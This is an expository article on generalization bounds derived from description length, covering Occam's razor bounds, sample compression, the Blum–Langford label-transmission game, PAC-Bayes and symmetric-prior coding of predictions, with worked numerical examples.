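# Generalization bounds from the description length of a model's predictions

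## The generalization gap, ghost data and description length

A generalization bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. One family of these bounds, based on data compression, considers a classifier's predictions on its n training examples and on n fresh examples from the same source, mixed so that nothing marks which set an example came from. If all these predictions can be conveyed by a description that is short relative to n, then on average the classifier's error rate on new data can be only slightly higher than its error rate on the training data. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) gives the simplest version, in which the expected difference between the two error rates is at most √(2R/n), where R is the length of the description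 in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Roughly, memorization takes many bits to describe. Suppose the labels in a data set are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. If a model reproduces n of them without a mistake, its predictions contain n random bits, and no scheme chosen beforehand can transmit n random bits in fewer than n bits on average. A model whose predictions fit into a much shorter message therefore cannot have memorized that many random details of its training set.

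### Training error and population error

Each example in a classification problem is a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, which is one of K classes. An unknown probability distribution generates the examples, and the training set S consists of n independent draws from it. A learning algorithm, or learner, takes S and returns a model W, which for a neural network means a setting of its weights. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses weather forecasting as a running example. The input is measurements such as barometric pressure and cloud cover, the label is rain or no rain, and the training set might be a hundred days of records. Independence is the only assumption in Langford's theory that nobody can verify. It is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart, but a poor one for consecutive days.

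The usual way to score a prediction is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over the training set is the training error, L̂(S, W), the fraction of training examples that W gets wrong. Its average over the whole distribution is the population error, L(W), the probability that W errs on a fresh draw. The generalization gap is the difference:

gap = L(W) − L̂(S, W)

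The term "generalization error" has more than one meaning in the literature. Langford notes that it sometimes refers to the population error, while Sefidgaran and colleagues use it for the gap.

A model can have a small generalization gap and still predict badly. One of Langford's imaginary classifiers predicts "no rain" every day, whatever the barometer reads, and gets 38 days out of 100 wrong. Its expected gap is zero because nothing in it came from the data. A lookup table that stores every training example can have a large gap, because its training error is zero but it may do no better than guessing on other inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), a review of information-theoretic methods, describes this problem, overfitting, as an excessive dependence of the trained parameters on the particular training set.

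A deterministic learner always produces the same model from the same training set. Neural-network training is usually randomized, since the initial weights, the order of the examples and dropout (switching off units at random during training) can all lead to different models from the same data. For a randomized learner, W is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on S, and the expected gap averages over both that draw and the training set. Predictions can be random too, in which case the loss on an example is the probability of a wrong label. A deterministic learner is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1.

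### Ghost data

We can't compute the population error directly because we don't know the distribution, but we can estimate it with a test set of m fresh examples that weren't used to choose W. Each test example behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability L(W), so the observed frequency of errors settles near L(W). In Langford's analysis, the test error lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the population error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 38 errors in 100 and δ = 0.1, this puts the population error between 0.26 and 0.50. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows the range to 0.30 to 0.47. With 10,000 test examples, the margin shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 1.2. The same reasoning fails for the training set because the learner used it to choose W.

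Ghost data is a hypothetical test set, S′, of n further independent draws from the same distribution as S. The learner never receives it. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, stress that ghost samples exist only in the analysis. They trace the device to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 work and report that the name goes back to Luc Devroye.

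The ghost sample can stand in for the unknown distribution for the same reason that a test set can. The model W does not depend on S′, so the expected ghost error equals the expected population error, and

expected gap = E[L̂(S′, W) − L̂(S, W)]

The right-hand side compares two samples of n examples each, which makes the problem finite. A distribution may cover infinitely many inputs, and a complete description of W would have to give its label for every one. There are at most K²ⁿ ways to label 2n particular inputs, so a finite message can always specify W's labels on them. The analysis shuffles the two samples together before coding, so that the code cannot favour the training examples.

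A theorist can bound the description length for every possible ghost sample without having one, but measuring it for a particular network requires real held-out examples to serve as the ghost sample. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement among the drawbacks of the approach.

### Codes, probabilities and information

A code assigns a string of binary digits, a codeword, to each object that one might want to describe. Take as objects the four forecasts that a rain classifier can make for a pair of days:

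| Forecasts for the two days | Codeword | Length in bits | Matching probability Q | Length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| rain, rain | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| dry, rain | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| rain, dry | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 |

This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can decode a run of codewords without separators. For example, the string 011010 can only be split into 0, 110 and 10. If "rain, rain" had the codeword 01 instead, a receiver who had read a 0 could not tell whether the codeword was over.

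Short codewords are scarce, and Kraft's inequality says exactly how scarce. If L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x, then in any prefix code

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all objects. Conversely, whenever a set of whole-number lengths satisfies the inequality, a prefix code with those lengths exists. It helps to think of a budget of 1, of which a codeword of length L uses up 2^(−L). The four codewords in the table use 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is the entire budget. Shortening "rain, rain" to one digit would leave nothing for the last two forecasts. It also follows that at most 2ᵏ objects can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, a fact that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use to explain why a learner that prefers short rules can generalize. This is the modern form of an Occam's razor argument.

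A code with lengths L(x) defines the probabilities Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), as in the table, because these numbers are positive and add up to at most 1. (If they add up to less than 1, the remainder belongs to an outcome that never occurs.) Conversely, any distribution Q defines a code in which x has length −log₂ Q(x), rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds less than one bit, and a code for an entire data set of labels incurs it only once, so theorists ignore it and allow fractional lengths. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence between codes and distributions the most important observation in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*.

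A distribution Q used in this role is called a prior, and whoever chooses it must not know which examples are training data and which are ghosts. Without some such condition, description length would be meaningless, because one could always design a code after the fact that describes the observed object with a single digit. Grünwald calculates that a code chosen beforehand has a probability below one in a million of compressing a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits.

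If objects occur with probabilities P(x), the code that matches P has the smallest expected length of all codes. That smallest expected length is the entropy of P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With the probabilities in the table, the entropy of the four forecasts is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. A code that used the same number of digits for every forecast would need 2 bits per forecast.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected extra length that results from coding with Q what P produces:

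KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose the classifier makes all four forecasts equally often. The code in the table then takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits on average, the entropy is 2 bits, and the divergence is the remaining 0.25 bits. If the classifier instead always forecasts "rain, rain", the entropy is zero and the divergence is 2 bits, the full length of the codeword. This case matters for generalization bounds because when a model's predictions on given inputs are certain, their KL divergence from the prior is their description length. The divergence is not symmetric, is never negative, and is zero only when P and Q agree. It is infinite if P assigns positive probability to an object that Q rules out. For example, a prior that assigned probability zero to "rain, dry" would have no codeword for it.

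Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. I(A; B) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same individual probabilities. In terms of coding, it is the average saving in the description of A when the receiver already knows B. With the probabilities in the table, a receiver who already knows whether the forecast is "dry, dry" needs no message half the time. The other half of the time, three forecasts remain, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and telling them apart takes 1.5 bits on average. The expected message is therefore 0.75 bits instead of 1.75, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Knowing the result of an unrelated coin toss would save nothing. In the study of generalization, A is typically something the learner produced and B is something about the data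 it learned from.

Base-2 logarithms give all of these quantities in bits, and natural logarithms give them in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.443 bits, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so the entropy of 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats. The R in √(2R/n) has to be in nats.

### Weights, predictions and representations

The message could describe any of several things about a trained network, the most obvious being its weights. If each weight takes a fixed number of bits, the description length is proportional to the number of weights. A network with ten million weights at 16 bits each takes 160 million bits, or about 111 million nats, which is far too long to give a useful bound with a training set of 50,000 images.

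With ten classes, 50,000 training images and 50,000 ghost images, writing out each of the same network's predicted labels separately takes 100,000 × ln 10 ≈ 230,000 nats, nearly 500 times fewer than describing its weights. This is still too many, because it makes √(2R/n) about 3, and the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. The bound is informative only when R is below n/2, here 25,000 nats, so the code has to exploit regularities in the predictions.

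Predictions can take far fewer bits to describe than weights because a great many weight settings give the same labels. Changing the eighth decimal place of one weight will rarely alter any of the 100,000 predictions, and renumbering the hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, never will. A description of the weights uses bits to distinguish between all these settings.

Sefidgaran and colleagues give an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model is a single threshold τ that predicts class 1 for inputs at or above τ and class 0 below it. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, and writing one down exactly can take infinitely many digits. But the labels of 2n distinct inputs depend only on which of the 2n + 1 intervals between and around them contains τ. For n = 1,000 there are 2,001 possible labelings, and a code that treats them equally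 needs about 11 bits, or 7.6 nats. This works only if the receiver already has the inputs. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) uses the same arrangement and ties several standard bounds to the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the unlabeled data.

On fixed inputs, a deterministic model's predictions are a function of its weights. A function of a random quantity never has more entropy than the quantity itself, so the predictions have at most the entropy of the weights. A short code for the weights therefore guarantees that a short code for the predictions exists. The threshold example shows that a short code for the predictions does not guarantee one for the weights.

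One can also describe a network's internal representations, the values that its earlier layers (the encoder) compute from an input and its later layers (the decoder) turn into a label. Yang, Shi and colleagues observe that research on compressing weights and research on compressing representations have developed largely separately. They also warn that some recent work uses "minimum description length" for a KL divergence between the distribution of the representations and a prior, which does not directly measure the description length of the model. Nor does the description length of predictions, which can be short even when the model that made them has no short description. Unlike class labels, representations usually consist of real numbers. An exact description of a real number may take infinitely many bits, so a finite message can often only approximate it.

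## Occam's razor bounds and the label-transmission game

The simplest bound based on description length uses the length of the classifier's own description. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth introduced it in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule that agrees with the observations is also a fast method of learning to predict. The same reasoning gives a numerical limit on the rule's error.

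### A code for hypotheses

A hypothesis is any model that the learner might return. Suppose we have chosen a prefix code for hypotheses before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the n training examples satisfies

population error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where L is the length of its codeword in bits and δ is a failure probability of our choice.

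The proof starts with a single hypothesis whose population error is greater than ε. It labels each independent example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all n right by luck is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is at most e^(−εn), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The learner, however, searches through many hypotheses for one that fits, and the more it can search, the more likely it is that at least one fits by chance. To account for this, we use the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. We divide the permitted failure probability δ among the hypotheses, giving a share of 2^(−L)·δ to each one with an L-bit codeword. Setting e^(−εn) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the right-hand side of the bound. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ.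 So, with probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly has a population error above its own limit, regardless of how the learner searched.

A 500-bit hypothesis is about as long as 60 characters of plain text. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 training examples, and δ = 0.01, its population error is at most (346.6 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 3.5%. Nearly all of this bound comes from the description length. Reducing δ to one in a million would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

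Most classifiers make some training errors. For these, Langford gives a version that bounds the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Only the first step of the proof changes. It now uses the fact that a fixed hypothesis's training error falls short of its population error by g or more with probability at most e^(−2ng²). With the same numbers, the gap can be as large as √(351.2/20,000), or about 13 percentage points, which is much weaker than 3.5% because of the square root. The formula is also pessimistic for accurate classifiers, because it allows for the fluctuations of a fair coin, and a coin that rarely lands on "error" fluctuates less. Langford's sharper version treats the training error and the population error as the biases of two coins and limits the KL divergence between them to (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 500-bit hypothesis with a training error of 10%, this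 limits the population error to about 19.7%, while the square-root formula allows 23.2%.

Langford also calculates how much wider the error interval becomes when a classifier is evaluated on its training data. Suppose that before seeing 100 days of weather records, we give the rule "no rain" a probability of 0.1, equivalent to a 3.3-bit codeword. If the rule then gets 38 of those days wrong, its population error lies between 0.22 and 0.54 at δ = 0.1. With the same δ, the interval was 0.26 to 0.50 when the 100 days were a separate test set.

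Such bounds can be tight enough to be useful. Langford reports results for decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of questions. The code records the choices made during training ("second choice, third choice, first choice"). The bounds were informative on every data set in the comparison, and on some of the smaller ones they beat the usual method of setting aside a fifth of the data for testing.

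He also proves that the bound can't be improved in general using only n, δ, the codeword length and the number of training errors. The proof constructs a learning problem in which the hypotheses err independently, so each has a separate chance of a misleadingly low training error, and the union bound is nearly tight. In practice, many hypotheses resemble each other. If they all made identical predictions, there would be only one such chance, and the ordinary test-set bound would apply to the training data, but the Occam bound would still include a penalty for the full codeword length.

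### Saved examples and network weights

A hypothesis with real-valued parameters may have no finite codeword. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, avoided this problem by describing the predictor through a few of its own training examples. A compression function selects a kernel of k examples from the n labeled training examples, and a reconstruction function builds a rule from the kernel. The rule must label all n examples correctly, including those left out of the kernel.

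For example, suppose the positive examples are the points inside some unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. Floyd and Warmuth explain that the learner needs to save only the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost positive examples. The smallest rectangle that contains these four points also contains all the other positive examples. It lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no negative ones.

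The proof again combines a calculation for one case with a union bound. Fix the positions of the k saved examples in the training set, say the 3rd, 17th, 512th and 9,000th. The reconstructed rule depends only on those examples, so the other n − k act as a test set. If the rule's population error is greater than ε, it gets them all right with probability less than (1 − ε)^(n−k). The number of ways to choose k positions out of n is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), and so the probability that the scheme produces a rule with error above ε is less than

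C(n, k) · (1 − ε)^(n−k)

With 10,000 examples and k = 4, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose which examples to keep, and the natural logarithm of that number is 33.7. For δ = 0.01, the error is then at most (33.7 + 4.6)/9,996, or 0.38%. The coordinates of the saved points can be real numbers of unlimited precision without adding to the description length, because the description only specifies which examples to keep.

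Littlestone and Warmuth also let the compression function pass on an extra message from a finite set, which multiplies the bound by the number of possible messages. For a union of several rectangles, the message would identify which saved points belong to which rectangle. If k = 0, leaving only the message, their theorem reduces to the one by Blumer and colleagues. According to *Unlabeled Compression Schemes Exceeding the VC-dimension*, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2015 that a compression scheme exists for every class of rules with finite VC dimension (a measure of the class's richness), although the size they guarantee is exponential in that dimension. Common learning algorithms don't try to keep the kernel small. Langford tried the bound on support vector machines, whose decision rule depends on only some of the training examples, and found that it worked poorly.

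For neural networks, the straightforward approach is to compress the weights. For the network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images, the zero-error bound falls below 100% only if the description is shorter than about 72,000 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. Researchers approach such figures by restricting training to a small number of directions in weight space and storing the coordinates coarsely. Lotfi and colleagues used this method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) to obtain the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, including some with nearly a billion weights. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues found that when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, larger models lose less accuracy from coarse storage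 and the bound on their prediction loss improves. Weight descriptions can therefore give informative bounds for very large models, but only with enormous amounts of data or severe compression. Sefidgaran and colleagues classify all of this work as an indirect way to describe labels.

### Alice and Bob

The game in Blum and Langford's paper does not require a hypothesis. Alice has n labeled training examples and n unlabeled test inputs. Bob has all 2n inputs but no labels. His inputs are in an agreed order, such as alphabetical, so he cannot tell which of them Alice has labels for. Alice sends him a string σ from a prefix code they agreed on beforehand, and Bob uses the string and the inputs to work out a label for every input.

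Alice doesn't know the true test labels either, so for those inputs she can only send predictions, typically from a classifier she has trained. Someone who knows the true labels then counts Bob's mistakes, a on the training inputs and b on the test inputs. The question is how large b can be if a is small and the string is short.

Bob must not know which inputs are for training and which are for testing. If he did, he and Alice could agree in advance that he would write "dry" for every training input and "rain" for every test input. In a place where it never rains, he would make no training errors without Alice sending any bits, but all his test labels would be wrong. When Bob doesn't know the split, any rule he follows has to treat training and test inputs alike.

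The theorem uses a probability that Blum and Langford call Bucket(n, a, b). Imagine a bucket with n red balls and n blue balls, from which someone draws a + b balls without putting any back. Bucket(n, a, b) is the probability that at least b of them are blue:

Bucket(n, a, b) = Σ C(n, t) · C(n, a + b − t) / C(2n, a + b)

where t, the number of blue balls, runs from b to a + b. The red balls stand for training examples, the blue ones for test examples, and the drawn balls for Bob's mistakes. With ten balls of each color and four draws, for instance, the chance that all four are blue is 210/4,845, or 4.3%, and the chance that at least three are blue is 29%. If Bob makes four mistakes on ten training and ten test inputs, it would therefore be fairly surprising to find all four among the test inputs, but not to find three of them there.

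Let b_max(n, a, δ) be the largest b for which Bucket(n, a, b) is at least δ. Blum and Langford's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training and test examples, every string σ in the code satisfies

b ≤ b_max(n, a, 2^(−|σ|) · δ)

where |σ| is the length of the string in bits.

The proof follows that of the Occam bound. For a fixed string σ and a fixed pool of 2n labeled examples, Bob's answers depend only on σ and the pooled inputs, so he makes mistakes on the same examples however the pool is divided into halves. Because all 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, every division is equally likely, and the number of mistakes in the test half has the same distribution as the number of blue balls. It exceeds b_max with probability less than 2^(−|σ|)·δ. By the union bound and Kraft's inequality, the probability that this happens for at least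 one string is at most δ.

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Before the game was introduced, Vapnik had used it to derive a bound for transduction, the task of labeling a given set of inputs instead of finding a rule for all possible inputs. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* describes his bound as rather tight but available only through a computational routine. b_max also generally has to be calculated by computer.

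### The case of no training errors

If Bob makes no mistakes on the training inputs, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose he makes b mistakes in all. The first falls in the test half with probability 1/2. If it does, n − 1 of the remaining 2n − 1 places are in the test half, so the second mistake falls there with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), slightly less than 1/2. The chance keeps shrinking with each further mistake, so the probability that all b fall in the test half is at most 2^(−b).

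This is smaller than the string's share of the failure probability, 2^(−|σ|)·δ, as soon as b is greater than |σ| + log₂(1/δ). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every string that gives no training errors satisfies

test error ≤ (|σ| + log₂(1/δ)) / n

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a 500-bit string gives a bound of (500 + 6.6)/10,000, or about 5.1%. The exact bucket calculation gives a slightly tighter bound of at most 497 test errors.

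The Occam bound gave 3.5% for the same numbers, compared with 5.1% here. Algebraically, the two results differ by a factor of 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, because 500 bits are only 347 nats. The game's limit is higher because it applies to the fraction of mistakes in one particular test sample, which can exceed the population error by chance, whereas the Occam bound limits the population error itself. The game's limit therefore has to allow for bad luck in the test as well as the good luck in training that the Occam proof covers. For example, a rule with a population error of 2.5% makes 250 mistakes on average in each half. To reach the game's limit, it must make none on the training half, which has a probability of roughly e^(−250), and twice its average number on the test half, which has a probability of roughly e^(−100). The combined probability is about e^(−350), close to the share of δ assigned to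 a 500-bit string.

The same effect appears when there are training errors. If Bob makes 1,000 mistakes on the training half, a rate of 10%, the theorem allows up to about 2,380 on the test half, or 23.8%. For a hypothesis of the same length and training error, Langford's divergence formula limits the population error to 19.7%.

### What Alice can send

Alice can choose what her string describes, and Langford's page *Quantitative Prediction Bounds* lists four families of bounds that the game unifies: Occam's razor, sample compression, PAC-Bayes and VC dimension.

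If the string is the codeword of a hypothesis, Bob applies the hypothesis to each of his inputs. This gives an Occam bound with |σ| = L, unchanged except for the factor of 1.44. As with the threshold classifiers, one string can represent all hypotheses that agree on the 2n inputs. Counting the labelings a class of rules can produce on these inputs leads to the VC-dimension bounds.

To get a sample compression bound, Alice tells Bob which of his inputs to use as the kernel, along with their labels, and he runs the reconstruction function himself. In the rectangle example, the saved points are all positive, so their labels need no bits. Specifying four of the 20,000 inputs takes log₂ C(20,000, 4) ≈ 52.6 bits. This gives a test error of at most (52.6 + 6.6)/10,000, or 0.59%, compared with 0.38% from Littlestone and Warmuth's bound. Alice's message reveals that four particular inputs were in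 the training set, but the bound still holds because the proof reserves a share of δ in advance for every message she might send.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a randomized classifier, which draws a new hypothesis from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. The learner may choose Q after seeing the training data, but must fix a prior P over hypotheses in advance. In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

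KL(average training error ‖ average population error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / n

where the left-hand side again compares two biased coins. If Q always draws the same hypothesis, KL(Q‖P) is the length of that hypothesis's codeword in nats. The bound is then Langford's sharper Occam bound with a small extra term, ln(n + 1)/n.

To see how a divergence can be the length of a message, suppose that many settings of a network's weights would suit Alice equally well, and that together they have a probability of 2^(−500) under P. The two players can agree beforehand on an endless list of random draws from P, and Alice can send the position of the first suitable entry. That position will be somewhere around 2⁵⁰⁰, so sending it takes about 500 bits, plus about 18 to say how many binary digits it has. The entry is a random draw from the suitable settings, so Q is P restricted to those settings,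 and KL(Q‖P) is exactly 500 bits. The message is shorter than an exact description of one chosen setting because Alice accepts whichever suitable setting comes first.

Langford applies the PAC-Bayes bound to linear classifiers, which predict a class from the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. Both P and Q are bell-shaped distributions over the weights, and Q's center is at distance μ from P's. The divergence is then μ²/2 nats regardless of the number of weights, so a shift of μ = 10 gives 50 nats, or 72 bits. A larger shift makes the randomized classifier behave more like the trained one, but lengthens the description. On eight data sets, the resulting bounds for support vector machines were informative, though not as good as those from a test set. Strictly speaking, they hold for the randomized classifier, not the trained machine.

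### Scoring clusterings

Banerjee and Langford's *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering* (2004) applies the game to clustering algorithms, which sort unlabeled items into groups. The results of different algorithms are hard to compare because each optimizes a different internal measure. Banerjee and Langford propose judging a clustering by how well it helps predict labels that the algorithm never saw.

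In the game, both players run the same clustering algorithm on all the inputs. For each cluster, Alice sends Bob the most common label among her training examples. With c clusters and K possible labels, this takes c log₂ K bits. A clustering scores well if it has few clusters and they match the true labels closely.

One of the eleven text collections consisted of about 3,000 messages from three internet newsgroups, on atheism, baseball and space. Half of the messages served as training data. Always guessing the same newsgroup would give an error rate of 66.7%. With three clusters the string has only 4.8 bits, and the best of ten runs of spherical k-means, an algorithm designed for text, gave a bound of 4.93% at δ = 0.1. But Alice picked that run after seeing the results, so she needs another 3.3 bits to tell Bob which of the ten to use, which raises the bound to 5.46%. If she also picks the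 number of clusters after seeing the results, she needs another 2.6 bits to send it, and the bound rises to 5.87%. A different algorithm did slightly better, at 5.67%. Naming the best of the six algorithms compared takes another 2.6 bits, which brings the final bound to about 6%.

Ordinary k-means separated the newsgroups less cleanly. Its best bound fell from 34.1% with three clusters to 17.2% with 13, even though each additional cluster lengthened the string by 1.6 bits. Some collections were much harder. For 300 messages from three newsgroups about computers, the best bound was 64%, hardly better than constant guessing. Still, the bound was below the error rate of the best constant guess on every collection, and Banerjee and Langford note that many of the bounds are competitive with those for classifiers trained on labels. An important reason is that Bob can reproduce the clustering from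 inputs he already has, so the string contains only what Alice learned from the labels.

### Choosing a code and finding a short string

The code may depend on the pooled inputs, as it does in the clustering experiments, but not on the labels or the split. Alice and Bob may also prepare several codes, as long as the string says which one Alice used. Cosma Shalizi objects, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, that the result only appears to depend on a special definition of simple rules. The theorem holds for any valid code, even one that gives its shortest codewords to the most convoluted rules. The bounds therefore show that a rule from a small set chosen in advance is unlikely to fit a large amount of data by luck, not that simple rules, in the everyday sense, are more likely to be true. A badly chosen code will give a correct but useless bound. Real knowledge of the problem helps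 because a code that reflects it will give short strings to the rules that turn out to fit.

The theorem also doesn't give Alice a way to find a short string. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* points out that computing the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is often hard. Its example uses conjunctions, which are rules such as "predict rain if the pressure is low and the sky is cloudy". Each condition in the rule excludes some of the negative examples, and together the conditions must exclude all of them. Finding the smallest sufficient set of conditions is a version of the set cover problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining negative examples, is fast but may use up to about ln n times as many conditions as necessary.

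Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 training examples, and the true rule has five conditions. Naming an attribute and its required value takes 11 bits, so the true rule takes about 55 bits to describe, and the Occam bound limits its error to about 0.4%. The greedy method is only guaranteed to find a rule with at most about 46 conditions. A rule of that length takes about 505 bits to describe, and the bound limits its error to 3.5%.

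## Coding the shuffled predictions

In Blum and Langford's game, Alice sends one string about one data set, and the limit on Bob's test errors comes from a sum of binomial coefficients that usually takes a computer to evaluate. Sefidgaran and colleagues keep the game's main idea of hiding which examples the learner saw, but they measure description length differently. They imagine many independent data sets, code the predictions for all of them in a single message, and divide its length by the number of data sets to get the rate R. This rate is a KL divergence, and for the best choice of code it equals the information that the predictions give about which examples the learner trained on.

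In the new construction, the sender and receiver both have the supersample, which consists of all 2n training and ghost examples in shuffled order, including their true labels. The sender transmits the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. In the setup with Alice and Bob, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice sends him the labels.

The receiver already has the true labels, so correct predictions take few nats to describe. The network in the earlier example has ten classes, 50,000 training images and 50,000 ghost images, and its predictions took 230,000 nats to write out one by one. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of the 100,000 images. A code that gives each true label a probability of 0.95, and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other nine classes, describes all the predictions in about 30,800 nats. The labels don't reveal which images were used for training, because training and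 ghost images come from the same distribution.

### Two ways to shuffle

The first way to shuffle keeps the examples in pairs. Training example i and ghost example i share positions i and i + n, and a fair coin toss determines which goes where. The selector J records the outcomes of all n tosses, so it has 2ⁿ equally likely values. Steinke and Zakynthinou's analysis uses the same pairing.

The second way is to pick any n of the 2n positions at random for the training examples, regardless of pairs, and leave the others for the ghost examples. The selector T is the set of positions picked, and it has C(2n, n) equally likely values. Blum and Langford's theorem uses this shuffle.

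With three training examples, J has 8 possible values and T has 20. If the supersample is shuffled with J, we still know that each pair contains exactly one training example, and finding it in one pair tells us nothing about the other pairs. With T, there are no pairs, but the positions are not independent, since once we have located all n training examples, we know that the rest are ghosts. Learning J completely takes n ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per training example. Learning T completely takes ln C(2n, n) nats, which is nearly twice as much when n is large.

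### Symmetric priors

The code comes from a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every possible list of 2n predictions, given the 2n true labels. Q must not favour the training positions over the ghost positions. Sefidgaran and colleagues define two versions of this condition, and in both, an example that changes places takes its label and prediction with it. A prior has type-I symmetry if its probabilities stay the same whenever the two members of a pair swap places, and type-II symmetry if they stay the same under every rearrangement of the 2n positions. Type-I priors are used with the selector J, and type-II priors with T.

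The code in the image example treats all positions alike, so its prior has both kinds of symmetry. A prior that gives higher probability to agreement between the two predictions in each pair has only type-I symmetry, because swapping the members of a pair preserves the agreement but regrouping the examples into new pairs may not. Every type-II prior is also a type-I prior, so J allows a wider choice of codes. Jean-Yves Audibert had already used the type-I condition in 2004, under the name "almost exchangeable".

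A learner that memorizes its training examples shows why the prior must be symmetric. Suppose that the labels are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and that no input appears twice. The learner gives the correct label for each training example and outputs 0 for every other input. Its error rate is 0 on the training data and 0.5 on new data, so its generalization gap is 0.5. A prior could assign probability 1 to the list with the true labels in the first n positions and 0s in the last n. If the training examples occupy the first n positions, the description then takes 0 nats, and a bound based on it would put the gap at zero. The symmetry condition rules out this prior, because swapping a training example with label 1 and a ghost example lowers the probability of the list from 1 to 0.

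### Coding many data sets together

Suppose we have m independent training sets, each with its own ghost sample. We train a model on each training set and shuffle each supersample with its own selector. This gives m lists of 2n predictions, or 2mn predictions in all. A codebook is a numbered list of candidate sequences of this length, which the sender and receiver agree on before anyone knows the predictions. The codebook may depend on the labels, since both parties have them. If the actual sequence is in the codebook, the sender only needs to transmit its number.

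If the codebook has e^(mR) entries, giving an entry's number takes mR nats, or R nats for each of the m data sets. Sefidgaran and colleagues call a rate R achievable if there are codebooks of at most this size in which the probability of finding the predictions tends to 1 as m grows.

This definition permits occasional failures, which makes the code much shorter. Claude Shannon discovered the effect in 1948. Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a biased coin in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*. Suppose the coin lands heads 10% of the time. Reporting a single toss takes one bit. For 1,000 tosses there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but nearly all of the probability is on sequences with about 100 heads, and only about 2⁴⁶⁴ sequences have exactly 100. A codebook that leaves out the improbable sequences will rarely fail,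 and as the number of tosses grows, the code length per toss falls toward the coin's entropy, 0.469 bits.

The memorizing learner behaves similarly. Let each data set consist of one training example and one ghost example. The table shows the learner's predictions for each combination of labels.

| True labels | Predictions if the first example is the training example | Predictions if the second example is the training example | Bits needed |
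|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the average length is 0.75 bits. A fixed-length code for a single data set must still use a full bit, because three of the four combinations require one. For a block of 100 data sets, an 80-bit message is too short about 10% of the time. For 1,000 data sets, an 800-bit message is too short about once in 10,000 times. Any rate above 0.75 bits per data set becomes reliable if the block is long enough.

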